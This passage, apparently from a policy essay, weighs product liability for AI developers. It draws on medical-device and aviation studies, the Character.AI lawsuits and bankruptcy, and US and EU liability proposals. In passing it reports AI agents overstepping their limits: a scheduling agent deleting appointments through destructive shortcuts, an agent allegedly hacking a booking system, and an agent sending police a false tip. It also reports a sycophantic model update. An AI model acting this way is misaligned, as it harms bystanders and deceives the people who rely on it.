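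A company that supplies a general AI model to thousands of businesses could likewise forbid medical uses and lose little revenue. But DuPont sold a raw material and did not help design the implant. An AI developer trains the model whose behaviour causes the harm, and it can test that behaviour before anyone uses the model in a clinic.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, by Galasso and Luo, provides the closest evidence on early releases. It combines data on lawsuits against leading medical device companies with records of their new products. After patients sued a company, it launched fewer new products, and so did other companies selling the same category of device. Launches in other categories did not fall, and patenting did not slow. The companies apparently kept inventing but became more cautious about what they sold.

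Lawsuits aren't randomly distributed among companies, so Galasso and Luo also used two regulatory changes that affected how likely patients were to sue. One concerned public information about injuries, and the other federal law overriding state law. These tests confirmed the fall in launches. Litigation also seemed to lead companies to develop safer devices. Fewer launches are not necessarily a loss, since some of the products that were never launched might have injured people.

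### Small aircraft after 1994

American companies shipped about 18,000 private and business planes in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, the best-known manufacturer, stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which generally ended manufacturers' liability for small planes once they were 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and the industry shipped about 2,800 planes in 2000. Liability probably kept some planes off the market, but it can't explain the whole decline, because shipments stayed far below their 1978 level.

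To measure the Act's effect on safety, Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes before and after they turned 18, the age at which manufacturers' liability ended. Planes became less likely to crash once their manufacturers were exempt. Helland and Tabarrok attribute this to **moral hazard**, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for an accident. Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful once they could no longer expect damages from the manufacturer.

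This is good evidence that users respond to liability rules, but poor evidence about how manufacturers respond, because they had designed and sold these planes many years before the exemption began. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to be careful because they could die in a crash, whereas a receptionist supervising an AI scheduling agent risks far less.

Under the Act, manufacturers remain liable to people who were not aboard the plane, and they lose the exemption if they knowingly withheld required safety information from the regulator. A replacement part starts a new 18-year period for claims about that part. If AI law followed this model, the patient could still sue, and each update would start a new period for claims about any fault it introduced.

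### Paying for risks that nobody could discover

Some European countries make manufacturers pay even for undiscoverable defects, while others allow a "development-risk defence" that exempts them. In 2004, the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, studied the defence's economic effects for the European Commission, using economic theory and the views of manufacturers, insurers and other interested groups. The foundation concluded that the defence protects innovation, because without it companies would have to move money from research into insurance, and those in high-technology industries might not find affordable insurance at all. It also thought the defence had helped keep Europe's product liability costs fairly stable.

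These conclusions are mostly informed opinion. Manufacturers and insurers had an interest in keeping the defence, and the foundation could not observe the research that companies would have abandoned without it. A large effect is also hard to reconcile with Wagner's evidence that no German manufacturer is known to have used the defence successfully, unless its existence discouraged people from suing.

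Finland has excluded the defence since its product liability law took effect in 1991. Nokia became the world's largest maker of mobile phones seven years later, so the exclusion evidently didn't stop Finnish companies from developing new technology. But Nokia is a weak test of the exclusion's effect, because phones rarely injure anyone and the company sold most of its phones in other countries, under their laws. Luxembourg's exclusion is an even weaker test. Together, the two countries have about 1.4 percent of the EU's population, and few companies would change their research plans for such a small market.

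German pharmaceutical law is more informative, because Germany is a large market and drugs sometimes cause injuries that nobody foresaw. After thalidomide, parliament made drug companies liable even for undiscoverable side effects, if the harm exceeds what medical science considers acceptable. It also required them to carry insurance or a similar guarantee. In return, the law capped compensation, more recently at €600,000 per person and €120 million per drug. Companies such as Bayer and Merck have continued to develop drugs under these rules.

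The German experience suggests that insurers will cover unknown risks if the law caps the total payout, but the cap can leave victims with very little. A fund of €120 million covers 200 claims of €600,000, but if a drug injured 4,000 people, as thalidomide did, they would receive an average of €30,000. Patients also struggled to prove that a drug had made them ill, until parliament eased the burden of proof in 2002. Drug companies may have tolerated the law partly because it cost them little.

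### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death on 22 October 2024, and Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Each company published a list of safety measures the same day, and larger changes followed:

| Date | Change | Recent lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate, more cautious model for teenagers | Texas families, 9 December |
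| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Raine, August |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | Several families, September |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages to protect minors | Seven suits, November |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Seven suits, November |

The dates fit the theory that liability makes developers more careful, but they don't prove it. An injury can prompt both a lawsuit and a safety measure, even if the lawsuit doesn't influence the company. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprinted CNN story, lists pop-ups about mental health resources among the changes Character.AI made after the lawsuits. But on the day Garcia sued, the company said its suicide-prevention pop-up was already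 in place. It might have added the pop-up because it expected a lawsuit, or because a boy had died.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, also demanded information about chatbots and children from both companies and five others. On 13 October, California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots. Character.AI announced its restriction on minors 16 days later, citing news reports and questions from regulators. It did not mention the lawsuits, but it had good reason to leave them out, since a jury might have treated a mention of them as an admission.

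Some developers acted without a lawsuit. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update four months before the Raines sued, and in early August 2025 it began reminding users to take breaks. Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers later that month, after Reuters reported on the company's internal rules.

Of the company's changes, the restriction on minors is the one most plausibly explained by legal pressure of some kind. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that minors held about a tenth of the company's 21 million American accounts. A company would hardly cut off that many users from its main feature just to improve its image. But nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the regulators. Internal emails presented at a trial might have made this clear, but Character.AI agreed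 to settle Garcia's case.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (court notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

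Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even if nobody had sued. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats these figures, which 404 Media published from the chief executive's court declaration. The company did cite potential litigation costs in its court filings, and the prospect of those costs may have put off investors who could have kept it going.

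The bankruptcy makes it harder for injured people to collect damages. The filing automatically paused lawsuits against the company, so a family must submit a claim to the bankruptcy court by a deadline. Lenders with security over the company's assets come first, along with the costs of the bankruptcy. Injured people normally share whatever is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors, and a family still waiting for settlement money would probably have to do the same. The company's liability insurance may provide more if it covers these claims.

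Character.ai's bankruptcy sales may not leave much money to share. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million, in cash and other consideration, for the app and its AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the larger bid at $24.7 million. If Disney pays entirely in cash, the sales would bring in about $45 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. The jury in *Benavides* ordered Tesla to pay over five times the sales total for a single crash.

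The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, so injured people would have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds rather than from the app's new owner. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the buyer's original contract required a court to find that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed. The new owner would still be responsible for its own conduct after the sale.

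Such orders don't always block lawsuits. In 2016, a federal appeals court let people sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, despite a similar order in the old company's bankruptcy. The old company knew or should have known about the fault but had not notified them. A family that Character.AI knew it had harmed but never notified could make the same argument, although the ruling doesn't bind courts in Delaware.

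Families can also sue Google, which the bankruptcy filing does not automatically protect. In its 2024 Purdue Pharma decision, the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan can't release other parties from liability without the claimants' consent. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion that year to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, so it could easily afford to pay damages. But a family would have to prove that Google shared responsibility for the harm.

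A judge is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. Hong reports that 42 attorneys general oppose the sale of the platform, mainly because it would transfer users' private chats. Character.AI now says it won't transfer minors' accounts. The chats are also evidence in the families' cases, so the court will need to make sure someone preserves them.

### Which findings carry over to AI?

Liability could improve AI products faster than it improved medical devices. A device maker may need years to redesign a product, and patients may keep the old version in their bodies. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can change it for every customer in a day. The public also loses less by waiting two more weeks for an agent than by waiting years for a new implant, so the fall in device launches may exaggerate what the public would lose if AI developers faced liability. Patent counts are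 a poor measure of AI innovation because developers keep many of their methods secret, and patents would not show whether an agent asks before deleting an appointment.

Some of the earlier effects are more likely in AI because there are so few leading developers. They sell similar chatbots and agents, so a large verdict against one would probably make the others cautious too, as lawsuits did among makers of the same type of medical device. If two or three developers stopped supplying clinics, they might have as few alternatives as the implant makers did. With so few developers, the effects will also be harder to measure. Galasso and Luo could compare many states and types of device, but each leading AI developer sells much the same models everywhere.

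Viscusi and Moore's result is harder to apply to AI because a failure can reach every user at once. A manufacturer whose products occasionally injure someone can predict its liability from past claims, but one bad update could take an AI developer from moderate to ruinous liability within a week, and its insurer would face all the claims together. The Fondazione Rosselli's concern about insurance is therefore more serious for AI than for most products, and Germany's combination of compulsory insurance and capped damages for drugs is probably the closest precedent. But the insurance argument concerns failures that nobody could have discovered. None of these studies examined a shield for a fault that the manufacturer had already measured and could have fixed cheaply, which is the protection the clinic's developer would need.

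## Should lawmakers give early releases a conditional shield?

Lawmakers could reasonably shield an early release if it had few users, those users knew its faults, and it ended on a fixed date. The shield should not block claims by injured bystanders, or claims over faults that the developer knew about or should have found. A shield that narrow would give developers little that their contracts don't already provide. The main American proposals are quite different, since some would also protect finished products and others would add liability.

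### What a limited release can teach

Laboratory testers can't anticipate everything real users do. Six receptionists at one clinic may share a login, while staff at another may write "cancel" beside patients who are just running late. A limited release lets a developer find the failures these habits cause while few people are at risk.

Suppose 50 clinics each use a scheduling agent once a day for 90 days, for a total of 4,500 runs. If a failure that the laboratory never reproduced occurs once in 1,500 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/1,500)⁴⁵⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. On average, it would happen three times, compared with 600 times if the developer had released the agent to 10,000 clinics. This assumes that the failures are independent and that somebody notices them.

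Ramakrishnan (2026) points out that society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan wants regulation, but supporters of a shield can use the same observation to argue that a developer that fears a lawsuit over every failure in a trial may skip the trial and release the agent to everyone at once.

Small developers can also argue that a start-up can't afford open-ended damages, and that a volunteer who publishes free code earns nothing from it and may never learn who uses it. OpenAI has argued that federal safety duties should fall on a few well-resourced laboratories, not on start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development.

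Caution also delays benefits. If an agent saves each clinic an hour of staff time per working day, 10,000 clinics lose roughly 210,000 hours when its release is delayed by a month. A court judging one injury has little reason to consider that lost time.

However, a limited release doesn't reveal every kind of failure. OpenAI first tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group of users, and they liked it. A trial is much more likely to reveal problems that users complain about, such as a clinic's lost appointments, than flattery.

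### Why a label is a poor basis for protection

Adding a label takes no effort, so if the words "research preview" were enough to limit liability, every developer would use them, including those that had tested nothing. A developer could also keep the label indefinitely or call each update a new preview. Gmail kept its beta label for five years, even without a legal incentive.

Bystanders don't benefit from a preview and never agree to its risks. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else from the class. Missing a fitness class is trivial, but the clinic's patient lost a treatment in much the same way.

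A small trial also creates little liability, so its developer may not need a shield. At a rate of one destructive shortcut in 200 runs, the trial with 50 clinics would produce about 22 shortcuts. If each costs $400 on average, the developer would expect to pay about $9,000. Over the same 90 days, a release to 10,000 clinics would cost the developer $1.8 million. Ordinary liability therefore gives developers a reason to start small, and a shield without a limit on users would weaken that reason. The start-up's main worry is one very serious injury, which it can insure against.

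### Bills that would protect developers

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), that would shield the largest developers from liability for a "critical harm" unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

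To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until release, and publish a report on its risk assessments. The bill sets no minimum level of safety for the protocol. A developer could skip these steps for a model it didn't expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A merely careless developer would keep its protection, and the bill offers the 100 or more victims no other source of compensation.

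OpenAI's spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said this approach would reduce serious risks while "still allowing this technology to get into the hands of the people", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). In its testimony, OpenAI warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". That concern is a reasonable argument for a single national standard, but Congress could set one without removing liability.

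SB 3444 usually wouldn't protect start-ups, the developers with the best case for a shield, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. It also wouldn't affect the clinic's patient, because one illness is far below the bill's threshold for harm.

Anthropic backed an opposing bill, as Munis (2026) reported in April. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). That month the legislature passed a different bill, which the governor signed in July. The law requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026).

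The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, has more useful conditions. It would protect developers from claims over an AI tool's errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it in their work for clients. The developer would have to publish documentation that includes the tool's known failures, and update it within 30 days of discovering a new one. Reckless developers would get no protection. The professional would remain responsible to the client, so a patient whose doctor relied carelessly on a bad suggestion could still sue the doctor, who is usually insured. The bill probably wouldn't cover the clinic's agent, because a receptionist clearing a backlog isn't exercising professional judgement.

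California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. As introduced, the bill made certification a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. Certification is better than the developer's own label because an outsider checks the model. But developers would choose and pay the certifiers, which might compete by being lenient. The defence would also block claims by injured bystanders who had never seen the certificate.

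### Proposals that would add liability

The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make clear that AI systems are products. It would let injured people bring federal product liability claims over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises, and would restrict contract terms that waive customers' rights. A developer could still cite a "preview" label as part of a warning, but not as a general exemption from liability. A similar Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, would treat a company that deploys an AI system as its developer if the company substantially changes the system or causes the harm by deliberately misusing it. A clinic that used its agent as supplied would not take on the developer's liability.

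The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is almost the reverse of SB 3444. It would make the largest developers strictly liable for catastrophes, which it defines as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers development and training as well as release, so a developer would also be liable for a catastrophe during an internal test. Contracts could not waive victims' rights or make customers reimburse the developer. In its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

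The institute's threshold could be awkward to apply because deaths count towards the 100 if they come from any of a developer's models within 12 months. A court might have to decide whether a chatbot caused dozens of unrelated deaths before it knew which liability rule applied to the first death. The bill also doesn't require insurance, so victims would still go unpaid if the developer didn't have enough money.

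The model bill treats open-weight models differently from services that developers run themselves. A large developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, even if someone else had modified the model. Volunteers and universities would be exempt unless they were large developers. The bill would mainly affect wealthy companies that publish their most capable models, and these companies might decide to keep those models private.

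Two proposals followed the summer's hacking incidents. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His suggestion seems inconsistent with OpenAI's earlier support for SB 3444, which would have protected a careless developer if its model had hacked a company and caused $1 billion of property damage.

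| Proposal | Effect on developers | Harm covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protects the largest if they publish safety documents | Certain disasters | Returned to committee in May 2026 |
| RISE Act | Protects those that document known failures | Errors in professional work | Not enacted |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Protects those with certified models | Injury and property damage | Stalled in committee in 2025 |
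| AI LEAD Act | Makes them liable for defective products | Injury, property damage and some other losses | Not enacted |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Makes the largest strictly liable | Catastrophes | Model text for states |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Adds civil and criminal liability | Hacking by agents | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| Altman's suggestion | Adds liability for companies with certain models | Cyberattacks by models | Outline only |

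Senior figures around President Trump have also opposed a shield, although they dislike most AI regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not relieve the laboratories of liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). His objection would also apply to SB 813's certificates.

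### What happens if American lawmakers do nothing

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Injured people would then have to show that the developer was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks this standard can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

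If Calo is right, careful developers already have most of the protection they need, and a shield against negligence claims would mainly help careless ones. The shield would still spare careful developers some legal costs and the risk that a jury gets the facts wrong. But lawmakers could reduce both by defining reasonable testing more clearly, without blocking valid claims.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Duke law professor Keith Porcaro (2026) argues that courts or state legislatures should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, so judges and juries would no longer have to work out reasonable care from cutting-edge research. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine's traditional focus on physical harm is an obstacle. A scheduling agent is even less likely to qualify as ultrahazardous than a model that can hack, since clinics can make it fairly safe by keeping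 deleted records.

### The European Parliament's split

In Europe, lawmakers disagree about whether to add to the new product liability rules. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability legislation. A 2022 European Commission proposal would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the proposal's withdrawal on national governments' reluctance and said the AI Act and the revised product liability directive already covered some of the same issues, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

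Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and is falling behind American and Chinese developers. But Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, has pointed out that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims. The split doesn't follow party lines exactly, since Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections with compulsory testing and liability requirements.

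Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Such an act could help people harmed by a model before its release, whom the product liability directive generally doesn't cover. Article 15 of the directive forbids national laws that limit a manufacturer's liability under it, so EU lawmakers would have to amend the directive before a European government could shield previews.

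### Experimental drugs and vaccines

Congress has shielded risky products before, but it attached strict conditions or gave injured people another source of payment. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients take drugs that the FDA has not approved. A patient must have a life-threatening condition, have exhausted the approved treatments, be unable to join a trial of the drug, and give written informed consent. The drug must have passed the first phase of human trials and be in active development. The manufacturer must report serious side effects to the FDA every year.

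In return, the Act generally bars claims against the manufacturer and the doctor, except for gross negligence or worse. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether that exception applies to manufacturers. The Act sets up no compensation fund. The lack of a fund is easier to defend for these patients than for the clinic's patient, because they choose the risk of taking the drug and may gain years of life.

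Vaccines are closer to the clinic's situation, since most recipients are children who can't consent and many of the benefits go to other people. By the mid-1980s, parents were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

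Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Injured people must first claim from a public fund, which pays without proof of fault and has paid out more than $5 billion. The fund limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, finances the fund. Claimants who reject the result can still sue, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the US Supreme Court held that they can't claim the vaccine's design was defective.

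A levy on AI agents could work similarly. If agents at 10,000 clinics seriously injured two patients a year in total, and each injury cost $1 million, an annual levy of $200 per clinic would cover the compensation. But careful and careless developers would pay the same levy per customer, so neither would gain much by making their agents safer. Vaccine makers can't sell a vaccine until the FDA has reviewed its safety, whereas a developer can release a preview without such a review. A levy would therefore have to depend on each developer's safety record or come with compulsory tests.

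A fund's value also depends on what it pays out. Congress created a separate programme for emergency products such as the COVID-19 vaccines. By 2025, people had filed more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims, and the programme had paid only a few dozen.

### Fifty clinics for ninety days

Suppose lawmakers tried a middle course. A developer could register an early release with a regulator and would then be immune from claims by its users, on these conditions:

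- At most 50 clinics take part, and each one first receives a one-page list of known failures and how often they happen.
- The release ends after 90 days. The regulator may allow one extension if the developer reports what it has learned.
- The developer records every deletion, can stop the agent remotely, and promptly tells the clinics about serious failures.
- The developer has insurance that pays injured patients.
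- The shield covers neither injuries to bystanders nor failures that the developer knew about or that reasonable tests would have revealed.

The developer in the clinic example would meet almost none of these conditions. It released its agent to any clinic that signed up, set no end date and did not share its test results. A developer that met the first four conditions would still have to compensate the patient, because the patient is a bystander. It would also have to pay for the deleted appointments, because it knew that the agent took destructive shortcuts.

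The words "or that reasonable tests would have revealed" are essential. Without them, a developer could keep its shield by not testing, just as the developer in the numerical example saved money by not looking for problems. Monitoring matters for a similar reason, because a developer learns very little from a 90-day trial if nobody reads the logs until the following year. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. According to Kahn, the company seems to have found out months later while searching old logs.

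The shield would still cover some failures. For example, the agent might merge the records of two patients with the same name, but only after importing data from an obsolete system that no reasonable tester would have thought to try. If the clinic noticed before anyone missed a treatment, it would lose only the staff time needed to fix its diary, which is the kind of risk it had agreed to take in return for early access.

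But beta terms like Anthropic's and OpenAI's already limit such a claim to $1,000 or nothing. Few developers would accept a user limit, an end date and compulsory insurance in return for so little extra protection. Lawmakers could also protect developers from punitive damages if the developers follow the rules honestly. This would not reduce the patient's compensation. Protection from the patient's own claim would attract more developers, but the patient would then need compensation from a fund like the one for vaccine injuries.

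A conditional shield would suit a start-up that runs its agent on its own servers, but not developers who publish their models' weights and so can't limit the number of users or recall copies after 90 days. The EU's exception for non-commercial open-source software fits volunteer developers better.

### What insurers can add

Insurance would help a start-up most with rare but serious injuries. Suppose the trial at 50 clinics has a 1 percent chance of injuring a patient so badly that compensation would cost $2 million. The expected cost is $20,000, so an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. Many start-ups could afford the premium, but very few could pay $2 million. An insurer can also ask for test results, insist that the agent keep deleted records, and charge less if it does. If a developer can't find cover at any reasonable price, insurers probably consider its product too risky.

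Insurers are less useful for new kinds of failure, because they have no past claims to base a price on. They also can't spread the risk if one bad update harms every customer at once. Some insurers will prefer not to cover these risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A developer's general liability policy may therefore not cover the agent.

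Ordinary liability insurance can't replace a liability rule either, because it pays only what the developer legally owes. If a statute abolished the patient's claim, the insurer would owe the patient nothing. Lawmakers who wanted both a shield and compensation would have to require a policy that pays injured patients directly, whoever was at fault.

An insurer can often cancel a policy if the customer hid important facts when buying it. If the clinic's developer had hidden its test results from the insurer too, the policy might be worthless to the patient. The law would need to make the insurer pay the patient first, then let it recover the money from the developer.
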